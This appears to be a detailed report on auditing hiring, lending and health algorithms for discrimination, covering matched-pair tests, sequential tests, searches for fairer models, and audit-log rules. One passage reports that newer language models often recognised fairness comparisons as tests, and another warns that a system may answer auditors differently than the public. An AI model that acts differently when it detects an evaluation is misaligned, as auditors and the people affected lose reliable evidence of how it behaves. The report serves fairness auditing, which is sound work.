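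Suppose a system accepts a CV in 60% of runs, whatever name is on it. By chance alone, it will accept one CV and reject the other in 48% of matched pairs (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so an auditor would need about 4,200 pairs to detect a 3-point gap in acceptance rates. Running each application ten times and comparing the averages reduces this to about 420 pairs. Both approaches take about 8,400 queries, so repetition helps mainly when good CVs are harder to obtain than queries. Repetition cannot show how the system would treat other kinds of CV.

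The auditor must also compare the spread among groups with the spread that chance would produce among the same number of groups. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues compared the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of six groups with the difference between two identical runs. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, and they took this for substantial bias. But six random numbers have, on average, a spread 2.25 times as large as the difference between two, so chance explained nearly all of it. In the corrected study, some small effects in hiring remained, with white male names scoring lowest.

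The format of the question can create a disparity too. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two CVs and forbade ties, the choices implied a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. The models often picked the first candidate. Once the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time and the apparent disparity disappeared. If an employer's own tool forces a choice, the auditor should force one too, but send each pair in both orders and include some pairs from the same group as a check.

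A tie can also be weak evidence of equal treatment. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the newer models tied every set of otherwise identical applications, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a hobby. When asked, the models also usually recognised these comparisons as fairness tests. The researchers therefore relied on rankings of candidates with varying qualifications, with each racial group appearing equally often at each level of quality. In those rankings, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any racial difference did.

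### Stopping early and ending without a verdict

Queries can be expensive, and a live service may block an account that sends too many, so an auditor may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But running an ordinary significance test after every query and stopping at the first significant result produces far too many false alarms, because each test is another chance to get a significant result by luck.

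A sequential test sets the stopping rule in advance. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, describe one with a tolerance, the largest gap that the auditor will accept. They set it at 5 percentage points and allowed up to 4,000 queries. Their test draws different people from a data pool instead of creating matched pairs. After each query, the auditor takes these steps:

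1. Find the pair of approval rates that best fits the answers so far, if the gap must be more than 5 points.
2. Do the same if the gap must be 5 points or less.
3. Divide the likelihood of the answers under the first pair by their likelihood under the second.
4. Report a violation if the result is at least 16, report compliance if it is about 0.21 or less, and otherwise send another query.

For example, if a system has approved 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the result is about 11 and the auditor continues testing. If those approval rates hold after 120 men and 120 women, the result is about 17 and the auditor reports a violation.

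Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried this on models that predict whether people earn more than $50,000, running each audit 20 times. The table shows four of these tests, covering three models. In all four, the true gap was above the tolerance. The first two rows compare all men and women, and the last two compare only the men and women who actually earned more than $50,000.

| True gap | Average number of queries | Audits with no verdict |
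|---|---|---|
| 17.2 points | 191 | 0% |
| 9.2 points | 2,349 | 25% |
| 8.2 points | 2,492 | 70% |
| 7.5 points | 2,751 | 80% |

The auditor has to distinguish the true gap from the 5-point tolerance, not from zero. A gap of 17 points is 12 points from the tolerance, but a gap of 8 is only 3 points from it. The number of queries needed rises roughly with the inverse square of that distance, so the 8-point gap takes about 16 times as many. Testing a system close to the tolerance will therefore often exhaust the query budget. The auditor should then report "no verdict" and the range of gaps that fit the data, and the vendor should not be able to advertise the result as a pass.

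More detailed outputs can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. For the model with the 9.2-point gap, access to raw internal scores cut the average from 2,349 queries to 708. But a gap in average scores is not the same as a gap in decisions, and the scores brought no consistent benefit in the tests limited to high earners.

A tolerance is better suited to comparing selection rates than to a matched-pair test. The law on disparate treatment does not permit an employer to treat 5% of applicants worse because of their race. In a matched-pair test, a tolerance can reflect the limits of what the auditor can detect, but it does not make smaller differences in treatment lawful.

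### What matched pairs miss

Matched pairs reveal unequal treatment of similar people, but not disparities that come from real differences between applicants. The hospital's software, for instance, would give a man and a woman with identical CVs the same score, even though fewer women pass because it awards points for unbroken employment. An auditor could instead send CVs that differ only in a career break and find that the break lowers the score. But to learn how much this disadvantages women, the auditor would need to know how many male and female applicants have had such a break.

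The test also covers only the hiring stage and the kinds of candidate that the auditor chose. Kline and colleagues warn that such studies can miss discrimination later in the hiring process or against applicants with other qualifications. A system may answer an auditor differently than it answers the public, a risk that Vadlamani and colleagues illustrate with Volkswagen's emissions scandal.

### Whether uninvited testing is legal

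Fictitious applications often breach a website's terms of service. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and researchers feared that breaching a site's terms could violate this law. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, two of the researchers who audited pymetrics, wanted to test hiring websites with invented job seekers and job adverts, so they and others sued the government to establish that this was legal.

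In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court ruled that violating a consumer website's terms is not by itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the Constitution protects audit research that violates those terms, and its ruling does not bind other courts. The Supreme Court then read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are allowed to obtain. It left open whether a contract, rather than a technical barrier, can put something off limits. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against bringing charges solely for creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, but a later administration can change it.

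Testers can still face civil claims. In a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, an appeals court found in 2022 that collecting public profiles probably did not violate the Act. Later that year, a lower court held that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through fake accounts. A website can also close a tester's account. When Kline and colleagues wrote, it was also unresolved whether organisations that test employers can themselves sue over what they find.

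The language-model experiments largely avoid these problems because the researchers paid for developer access or downloaded the models. But they tested general-purpose models using instructions they wrote themselves, not the products that employers use. An auditor generally needs permission or legal authority to test such a product without breaching its terms. New York City's Commission on Human Rights, for example, has a mandate to test for discrimination in housing and employment, and has helped researchers run matched-pair tests of landlords and employers.

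## Judging whether a disparity is justified or avoidable

A disparity is a reason to investigate a system, but it does not establish whether the system is unfair. The hospital, for example, could argue that its male applicants were more likely to do the job well. To test that claim, an auditor has to find out whether the score predicts anything about clerks' work and, if so, whether that matches what the hospital needs. Even if it does, another model might serve the hospital about as well with a smaller disparity.

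### Whether the predictions hold for every group

Vendors usually show that a system works by comparing its predictions with real outcomes for people who were not in the training data. An auditor should repeat the comparison for each group, because a model can be accurate on average while overestimating risk for one group and underestimating it for another.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues examined 79,251 personal loans from a US online platform, all made in 2019. They reasoned that a lender that prices risk correctly should earn a similar return from every group, since higher interest makes up for more defaults. The annual return was 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It was 9.1% for women and 8.3% for men. Relative to their risk, Black borrowers and men had received favourable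 terms, while women had paid too much.

The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same inputs, which excluded race and sex. The substitute underestimated default rates for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated them for women. Approval rates alone would not have revealed these errors. But a comparison of profits covers only people who got loans, so a lender could refuse creditworthy Black applicants at random and still pass that test.

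Coots and colleagues add that creditworthiness is the only justification US courts have accepted for a disparity in lending. A lender could not defend charging women more by showing that women were willing to pay the higher price.

### A health programme that predicted cost instead of illness

A model can also accurately predict the wrong thing. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

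The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race as an input, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 and white patients' care $4,995. Yet at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

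The two results are consistent because the health system spent, on average, $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate forecast of cost was therefore bound to understate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases.

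To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A health system could not simply adopt this procedure, because it swaps patients by race.

A more practical experiment was to train new models, again without race, to predict different things. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top-scoring 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share, though it remained far below the 46.5% in the simulation. The chronic-conditions model was worse at identifying high-cost patients. Those it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for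 the cost model.

Illness or avoidable hospital costs would have matched the programme's purpose more closely than overall cost, because such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises. The manufacturer had a reasonable defence for predicting cost, since the programme was partly meant to save money and the practice was standard across the industry. But Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that such programmes do not reduce spending overall, and the industry standard shows only that cost data were convenient.

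Involving doctors did little to fix the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have produced 26.9%.

These figures describe one algorithm more than ten years ago and don't show what the hospital uses now. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines the choice of inputs in the same case. An input can improve a forecast of cost while making the model worse at finding sick people. For example, patients who live far from a specialist may cost less because they cannot get there, so a model that uses distance would give them lower scores. An auditor who finds a doubtful target should also question the inputs.

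### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

If the target is sound, the auditor can look for another model that predicts it about as well with a smaller disparity. This usually requires the training data and the ability to retrain the model.

1. Decide in advance how many people the model should approve, how to measure its accuracy and which groups to compare.
2. Train many versions. The auditor can remove or replace features, give some training examples more weight, change the model's settings, or penalise disparities during training.
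3. Calculate each version's accuracy and impact ratio on people left out of the training data, and plot one against the other.
4. Discard any version that another beats on both measures.
5. Test the remaining versions on fresh data, since the best of several hundred probably owes part of its result to luck.

With a penalty, the training process minimises a sum:

Prediction error + λ × gap between groups

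If λ is zero, only accuracy counts. Raising it makes the process accept more error in return for a smaller gap.

Searches for less discriminatory models often find one. In the experiments in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), models trained for the same task frequently differed by about 20% in disparate impact but usually by less than 5% in accuracy. The largest trade-off came from one type of model trained on mortgage data, where choosing the model with the lowest disparity could reduce accuracy by about 5%. The researchers used public data with fewer features than a lender would have, so a company's results could differ.

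Suppose a lender's search produces these four models.

| Model | Accuracy | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 80.0% | 0.72 |
| B | 79.5% | 0.86 |
| C | 79.1% | 0.81 |
| D | 76.0% | 0.95 |

The auditor can discard C because B is better on both measures. D is much less accurate, so the argument will probably be about A and B.

How much a half-point difference in accuracy matters depends on who the extra mistakes concern. Say the lender tests both models on 6,000 past borrowers, half from each group. Each model would approve 1,500 people from group X. From group Y, A would approve 1,080 and B would approve 1,290. In the simplest case, the models disagree only about the 210 extra people B approves, of whom 90 repaid and 120 defaulted. B therefore makes 30 more mistakes than A, which is 0.5% of 6,000.

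The lender would point to the 120 defaults. If a default costs $4,000 and a repaid loan earns $1,000, switching to B would cost the lender $390,000. The accuracy figure doesn't reflect this loss because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. Rejected applicants would answer that A rejects 90 people from group Y who would have repaid, and that it fails the four-fifths rule. They might add that the lender's accuracy varies by more than half a point from year to year anyway.

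They could also object that the comparison is unfair to B because it approves 210 more people in total. A lender could raise B's pass mark until both models approve 2,580 people and compare defaults and impact ratios again. An auditor should make that comparison before anyone argues about the cost.

### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed published search of this kind concerns Upstart, a US company whose model assesses personal loan applicants for banks using their education as well as their credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, reported that Upstart charged otherwise similar applicants more if they had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this, but agreed to independent monitoring by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax. The contract, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), required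 the firm to test for adverse impact and look for alternatives that would keep the model's predictive power.

*Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes how the monitor, Relman Colfax, built a close copy of Upstart's main model, used it to search for alternatives, and planned to check promising ones inside Upstart's own systems. The team used BISG estimates of race as probabilities. For part of the work, it saw generic labels instead of the names of the model's inputs. The public reports omit the actual impact ratios, so outsiders cannot check the size of the disparity.

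The monitor searched for alternatives whenever a group's impact ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was statistically significant. It chose a stricter threshold than 0.8 because developers can adjust and retest an automated model more easily than most hiring procedures. Only the ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.90. The monitor found no single input that appeared to act as a close proxy for race, but could not test whether combinations of inputs did.

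Relman Colfax's 2022 report compared two of the alternatives with the existing model. The error points are units of Upstart's confidential measure, which covers both defaults and early repayments.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher, but figure withheld | At least 0.90 |
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in loans accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
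| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart would have gained from either model because it earns a fee on each loan, while the lenders and investors would have borne the loss. But the profit estimates depend on the existing model's predictions being correct, and the monitor had evidence that this model predicted too many defaults.

The monitor considered Model 2 a viable alternative and Model 4 too inaccurate, based on how much the existing model's measured error would vary between test samples. That error had about a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of its average, and Model 2's error was inside that range. In a separate experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline model on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. That result is weaker than it looks, because the team had used later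 data to decide which inputs to remove.

Upstart had replaced its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor recommended its own method instead of Model 2. According to Relman Colfax's final report (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but rejected the standard for accuracy. Upstart argued that its investors are highly sensitive to accuracy and that it should compare the two models directly on the same borrowers.

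The lender's choice between A and B depends on which approach it uses. With 6,000 test cases, the 68% range around A's accuracy runs from about 79.5% to 80.5%, so B just qualifies under the monitor's approach. A direct comparison uses only the 210 borrowers about whom the models disagree. McNemar's test gives (120 − 90 − 1)² ÷ 210, or 4.0, above the 3.84 needed for significance, so the lender would reject B as less accurate under Upstart's approach.

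Upstart's method was better for deciding which model is more accurate, because it tests both models on the same borrowers and much of the random variation cancels out. But a statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter. The monitor warned that companies insisting on equal accuracy would rarely adopt an alternative, and that their testing could become "window-dressing". The monitor's own range is also a poor measure of importance, because it shrinks as the test data grows. The monitor calculated that its range would fall from 10 points to about 5 if it used as many test samples as Upstart did.

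A more convincing standard is the loss of accuracy that a company already tolerates elsewhere. The monitor reports that some lenders accept a drop of up to 5% on a common accuracy measure before rebuilding a model, and would struggle to call the same drop unacceptable in an alternative model. The standard can also favour the company. Upstart typically considered an improvement of one error point enough to justify an update, so it could credibly claim that a difference of 4.8 points mattered.

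The monitor found higher interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but the differences were below its threshold for further investigation. Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) nevertheless states that the monitor found no pricing disparities, so public summaries of the monitorship need careful reading. The CFPB's retreat from disparate impact has since weakened the legal pressure on lenders to search for alternatives.

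### Which routes from group to outcome are legitimate

Arguments about whether a disparity is justified are often about its causes. In causal analysis, an auditor draws a diagram with an arrow for each influence and traces the routes from group membership to the decision. At the hospital, sex could affect the score directly, through career breaks, or through a qualification that fewer women have. A direct effect is disparate treatment. An effect through a qualification that the work requires is generally legitimate, but the legitimacy of an effect through career breaks is open to dispute.

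Suppose the hospital's records show the following.

| | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|
| No career break | 192 of 320 (60%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| Career break | 8 of 80 (10%) | 15 of 150 (10%) |
| Everyone | 200 of 400 (50%) | 105 of 300 (35%) |

The impact ratio is 1.00 if the auditor compares only people with the same history, and 0.70 if the auditor compares all applicants. Both calculations are correct. Which one to rely on depends on whether the hospital is entitled to mark people down for a career break, and collecting more records would not settle that. When Relman Colfax monitored Upstart, it faced the same choice and measured the disparity without adjusting for credit criteria. If it had adjusted for them, it would have assumed that no fairer criteria existed, when its task was to find out whether they did.

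Auditors also cannot always tell from data which arrows belong in the diagram. Kusner and Loftus give the example of work visas in a 2020 article, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A person's country of origin influences their religion, and both may influence the decision. Without further assumptions, the records could look identical whether or not religion played a part. The hospital's table has the same weakness. If people returning from a career break also tend to have out-of-date training, the software might be penalising either the break or the training. A matched-pair test could separate the two.

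Kusner and Loftus favour counterfactual fairness, which requires a decision to be the same as it would have been if the person had belonged to a different group. In their causal diagram, a visa decision based only on a person's type of work meets this standard for religion, but it would fail if religion influenced the work people do. The standard is stricter than US employment law, since it would rule out even an essential qualification if sex affected who obtained it. Auditors who use causal analysis should publish their diagram and show how the result changes when they add or remove a doubtful arrow.

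### Whether adjusting for race is itself discrimination

Correcting a model's errors can require information that the law forbids using. Coots and colleagues trained a second model that included estimated race and sex, and its predictions matched each group's actual default rate. It would lower approval rates by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raise them by 1.5 points for women. Black borrowers' average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points. The researchers present the model only as an illustration, because a lender that used it would commit disparate treatment. Using it would also widen the racial gap in approvals, which is another case where fairness measures conflict.

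The Office of Legal Counsel objects to neutral changes made for racial reasons. That objection could also apply to the search for alternatives, because the developer picks a model partly for its racial results.

One reply, suggested by Relman Colfax's approach, is that although the developer uses group data to find the alternative, the finished model never receives an applicant's race and scores everyone by the same rule. US employment law makes a similar distinction. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores on the basis of race or sex, but in *Ricci* the Supreme Court accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

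The reply is less convincing if the alternative works by rewarding proxies. A model trained with a heavy penalty might give points for living in certain postcodes only because more Black applicants live there. The auditor should therefore check whether each input helps predict the outcome within each racial group, not just through its correlation with race. Replacing a bad target is easier to defend, since a health system can justify predicting illness instead of cost without mentioning race.

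## What audit trails and logs can and cannot reveal

An auditor can rerun a model on past applicants only if someone has kept the applications, the model and the results. Several laws now require companies to keep parts of this audit trail, but most were not written mainly to support discrimination testing.

### The record of one decision

Suppose the hospital now requires a recruiter to confirm or overrule every recommendation. A useful record of one application might look like this.

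| Field | Entry | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Received 3 September 2025, 09:14; scored 09:15 | Links the decision to the rules then in force |
| Inputs as received | Copy of the form, including 11 years' experience and a 14-month career break | Allows a rerun |
| Model version | 4.2 | Identifies the software behind the score |
| Threshold version | Pass mark of 70, set on 12 January 2025 | Separates the hospital's choices from the vendor's |
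| Score | 66 | Lets the auditor try other pass marks |
| Recommendation | Do not interview | Provides a baseline for the recruiter's action |
| Human action and reason | Recruiter 8 confirmed after 9 seconds: "below pass mark" | Helps to show whether the review was a formality |
| Outcome | Rejection sent on 5 September | Gives the selection rate |
| Appeal | Received 12 September; second recruiter granted an interview on 20 September | Reveals decisions that the hospital itself reversed |

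The log has to keep the original form. If the software converts dates of employment into years of experience and gets some of them wrong, an auditor who has only the converted figures will not notice the errors. The result of the appeal also needs its own field, because if the hospital replaced "rejected" with "interviewed", it would erase the record of the first decision.

An auditor might put six questions to this record.

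| Question | Answered? |
|---|---|
| Which model and pass mark produced the decision? | Yes |
| Did the recruiter overrule the score? | Yes |
| Would the same form get the same score again? | Only if the vendor kept version 4.2 |
| Do women pass less often than men? | Not without many such records and group labels |
| Who never reached the system? | No |
| Why did the model give this form 66? | No |

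An auditor can use a logged version number to rerun a decision only if the vendor has kept that version, the code that prepares the inputs, and a copy of any outside data the system looked up, such as a credit file.

With all of these records, an auditor can change the career break on a real applicant's form and score it again. Unlike a test with an invented CV, this would show how many points a real applicant lost because of the break, but not why the vendor's training process produced that penalty.

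Application logs don't include people who never saw the advert or gave up halfway through the form, so an auditor has to look for them in other sources.

### Patterns across many records

The version field can show when a disparity began. The hospital's impact ratio of 0.70 for the year could conceal the following history.

| Model version | Men who passed | Women who passed | Impact ratio for women |
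|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 (January to June) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 75 of 150 (50%) | 1.00 |
| 4.2 (July to December) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 30 of 150 (20%) | 0.40 |
| Whole year | 200 of 400 (50%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | 0.70 |

The July update is the obvious explanation, but the women who applied in the second half of the year may have differed from those who applied in the first. The auditor can test this by running the forms from January to June through version 4.2. If the women's pass rate falls to about 20% on those forms too, the update caused the gap.

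Records of human review need to include the software's recommendation as well as the final decision. Of the hospital's applicants, 200 men and 195 women scored below 70. Suppose recruiters overrule the score and select 30 of those men and 9 of those women. The selection rates rise to 57.5% for men and 38% for women, and the impact ratio falls from 0.70 to 0.66. Most of this gap comes from the software's scores, but the recruiters' decisions widened it.

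If recruiters almost never overrule the score, the model may be very good, or the recruiters may be approving whatever it recommends. Review times help distinguish the two, since nobody can read an application properly in nine seconds. The hospital could also insert a few test applications with obviously wrong scores and count how many the recruiters catch.

Companies often have little evidence of this kind. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that some companies offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would include the reviewer's name, what they had authority to decide, and what they did when the system behaved abnormally.

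### An audit limited by missing records

Galdón-Clavell's audit of Barcelona's employment agency could not establish why women were less likely than men to reach the shortlist for full-time vacancies, because the agency's records of its searches were incomplete.

At least three explanations fit the remaining evidence. An analyst might have used a filter to exclude women, which would be disparate treatment. The search platform might have ranked women lower, or the analysts might have passed over them when reading the results. Each explanation would need a different remedy from a different organisation. A log of each search's filters and full ranked results would have made it much easier to tell which explanation was right.

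The pymetrics records were much better. With a score and a recommendation for every application, Bommasani and colleagues could examine each position separately.

### Who has to keep what, and for how long

| Law | Who keeps the records | What they keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Vendors of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | Six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | Six months |
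| California's employment rules | Employers and other covered entities | Applications, selection criteria, automated-decision data and other employment records | Four years |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Deployers | Records needed to demonstrate compliance | Three years after the decision |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Vendors | Records needed to demonstrate compliance, including version identifiers, changelogs and update notices | Three years after creating the record |

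In the EU, Article 12 is a design requirement. From December 2027, high-risk systems for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. As the official text in the European Commission's *Article 12* sets out, the logs must serve three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
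- helping the vendor to monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the deployer to monitor its operation

Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and not for other uses such as hiring. Remote biometric identification systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

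Articles 19 and 26(6) require logs to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise, according to the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and *Article 26*. Banks and other financial institutions covered by EU governance rules keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires, according to the text published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

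These duties only partly serve discrimination testing. The risks in question include risks to fundamental rights, so discrimination is within the law's purpose. But a log built to catch risky events may omit routine decisions, and an auditor needs a record of every decision to calculate a selection rate. If the hospital's system stored only errors, unusual inputs and overrides, the log could meet some monitoring needs, but the hospital might still be unable to calculate what share of women passed.

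The limit to logs "under their control" can also leave the audit trail divided between the hospital and its vendor. If the hospital uses software that runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may hold the inputs and scores while the hospital holds the recruiters' decisions. The hospital's contract should therefore give it a copy of the vendor's logs, with an application number that links them to the hospital's own records.

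Six months of logs can be too little for a statistical test. In the earlier example with 560 applicants, the gap between the groups had a z of 2.7. If those applicants represent a year of decisions, half a year at the same rates would give a z of 1.9, just too low to be significant. Six months is hardly appropriate to the purpose for an employer that recruits once a year, but the Act initially leaves that judgement to the employer.

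California's rules are more useful to an auditor because they are part of the state's employment discrimination law. They took effect on 1 October 2025 and extended the record retention period from two years to four, as Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025) explains. The four years start when the employer creates the record or takes the personnel action, whichever is later, according to the California Employers Association's *AI and Employee Data* (2026).

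The final rules are narrower than the first draft, which would have covered all the data used to train a model. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues (2025), in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, interpret the final version as covering a system's inputs and outputs, plus any data used to design or customise it for a particular employer. The final rules also drop a proposed duty on companies that only sell or provide such tools. An auditor can therefore expect to find scores at the employer but may not find general training data anywhere.

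The same rules make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. That gives employers a reason to keep their audit reports, although a report showing a gap that the employer did not act on could help the other side.

Colorado's law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May 2026 that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires deployers to keep the records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", but the duties they must comply with concern notices, corrections and human review, and include no test for disparate impact. Much of the paperwork concerns people who received an adverse decision, so a deployer could argue that it complied without keeping the scores of everyone it accepted. An auditor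 would then be unable to compare the scores of accepted and rejected people.

The law gives auditors a useful standard for human review. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence and "not default to the system output". An auditor cannot establish any of this from a log that contains only the recruiter's final click. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the record-keeping duty, as Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) points out, but people can still bring claims under existing discrimination law.

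### The unfinished technical standards

The AI Act specifies little about what a log must contain, so companies will look to technical standards for the details. Two are in preparation, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. The European committee for standardisation, CEN, lists a publication date of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1, about six months before the logging duties apply. If the EU then cites that standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the law.

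The 2025 draft of the international standard, previewed in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes a log entry that can include a time, a source, a type of event, the data itself and a measure of severity. It gives a user overriding the system as one example of an event. It also lists the detection of unwanted bias as a reason to create an entry, but a company can log this only if it already measures bias, which generally requires group labels.

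The draft makes risk the main basis for choosing what to log, and requires companies to explain and justify their criteria. An auditor should ask for that explanation early, since it may reveal that the company never stored routine rejections.

The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to verify that a system was working like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. Software that had penalised career breaks since its release would pass that check. Another provision, which could help auditors more, requires companies to keep logs where a harm is irreversible until someone can identify the harm and establish its cause. Hiring logs could then be kept for well over six months, if companies accept that losing a job opportunity is irreversible.

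### Proving that nobody altered the log

A company under investigation might edit its records. One protection is to give each entry a short code, called a hash, calculated from the entry and the previous entry's hash. Changing an entry then changes its hash and every later one.

In a toy version, the starting code is 100. Each new entry's code is the last three digits of the previous code times 7 plus the applicant's score. Suppose the hospital interviewed the second applicant despite a score of 66, and someone later changes the score to 71 to hide the exception.

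| Entry | Original score | Original code | Score after the edit | Code after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 774 | 74 | 774 |
| 2 | 66 | 484 | 71 | 489 |
| 3 | 81 | 469 | 81 | 504 |

An auditor who received the code 469 before the edit can recalculate the chain, get 504 and know that something has changed. With this simple arithmetic, the editor could escape detection by also changing the third score to 46, which brings the last code back to 469. Real hash functions make it practically impossible to find such a match.

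To detect changes to the log, the auditor must have obtained its last hash beforehand. Otherwise the company could edit the log, recalculate every hash and present a chain that looks intact. A company can solve this problem by regularly sending its latest hash to a regulator or another outsider, who learns nothing about the applicants from it.

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, built a prototype for credit decisions. Each signed record contains the inputs, the prediction, the time, and the model and policy versions. The system arranges the records' hashes in a tree, so an auditor can check one record without downloading the whole log. With 10,000 records, that check requires about 70 hashes, because an ordinary tree of this kind requires the other hashes in the same group of up to 32 at each level. Kareem and Çeliktaş give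 a figure of about three, which is the number of levels in the tree. Seventy hashes is still a small download, and the prototype could produce about 4,120 records a second, so download size and speed are not strong objections to keeping such a log.

Each record also includes a hash of a causal diagram, in which the lender has declared which routes from sex to the decision are legitimate. The hash prevents the lender from secretly changing the diagram after a complaint, but it can't show whether the diagram was correct to begin with. In a simulation with a built-in penalty for one sex, by the method's estimate, 43% of decisions would change if sex changed along the forbidden routes. When the researchers left the direct route out of the diagram, the estimate fell to 1.2%.

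Chained hashes prove only that nobody changed an entry after someone outside the company received the hash. The entry may have been false when the company wrote it, and Kareem and Çeliktaş assume that the issuer is honest. For example, a recruiter can type "insufficient experience" as the reason for a rejection that had another cause. The company can also leave decisions out of the log. An auditor can check for omissions by comparing the log with counts from other sources, such as the number of rejection emails sent or assessments listed on the vendor's invoice.

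### Systems built on language models

A language model may give different answers to the same application, so a rerun cannot verify a logged decision. The rerun may accept an application that the log shows as rejected, even if nobody tampered with anything. The company must therefore store the model's original answer, along with the full instructions and settings.

Reruns can still expose a problem in a batch of records. Suppose an auditor finds 100 applications that the model accepts in about 60% of reruns. The log should contain around 40 rejections, and the number would rarely exceed 50 by chance. If the log contains 70, the model or its instructions have probably changed, or the log is wrong.

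Vendors can also update a model without changing the name customers use to access it, so a deployer should log the exact dated version where the vendor provides one. The deployer can also send the model the same 200 test applications every week and store the answers. This would reveal a large change in the model's behaviour, but 200 applications are too few to measure a small gap between groups.

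Colorado will require vendors to notify deployers of material updates within a reasonable time. An update is material if the vendor knows, or should know, that it is likely to materially affect the system's outputs in a way relevant to the system's intended use. A vendor that tests only average accuracy might not notice that an update has lowered one group's scores. The duty covers only systems marketed, configured or licensed for consequential decisions, so if the hospital wrote its own screening instructions for a general-purpose model, the model's developer might not have to notify it of updates.

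Some systems reach a decision through a series of steps. For example, one model call might extract facts from a CV, a second might summarise them, and a third might score the summary against the job advert. If the summary turns "led a team of six" into "worked in a team", the applicant may get an unfairly low score even though the scoring step works perfectly. An auditor who has only the CV and the score cannot tell which step caused the error.

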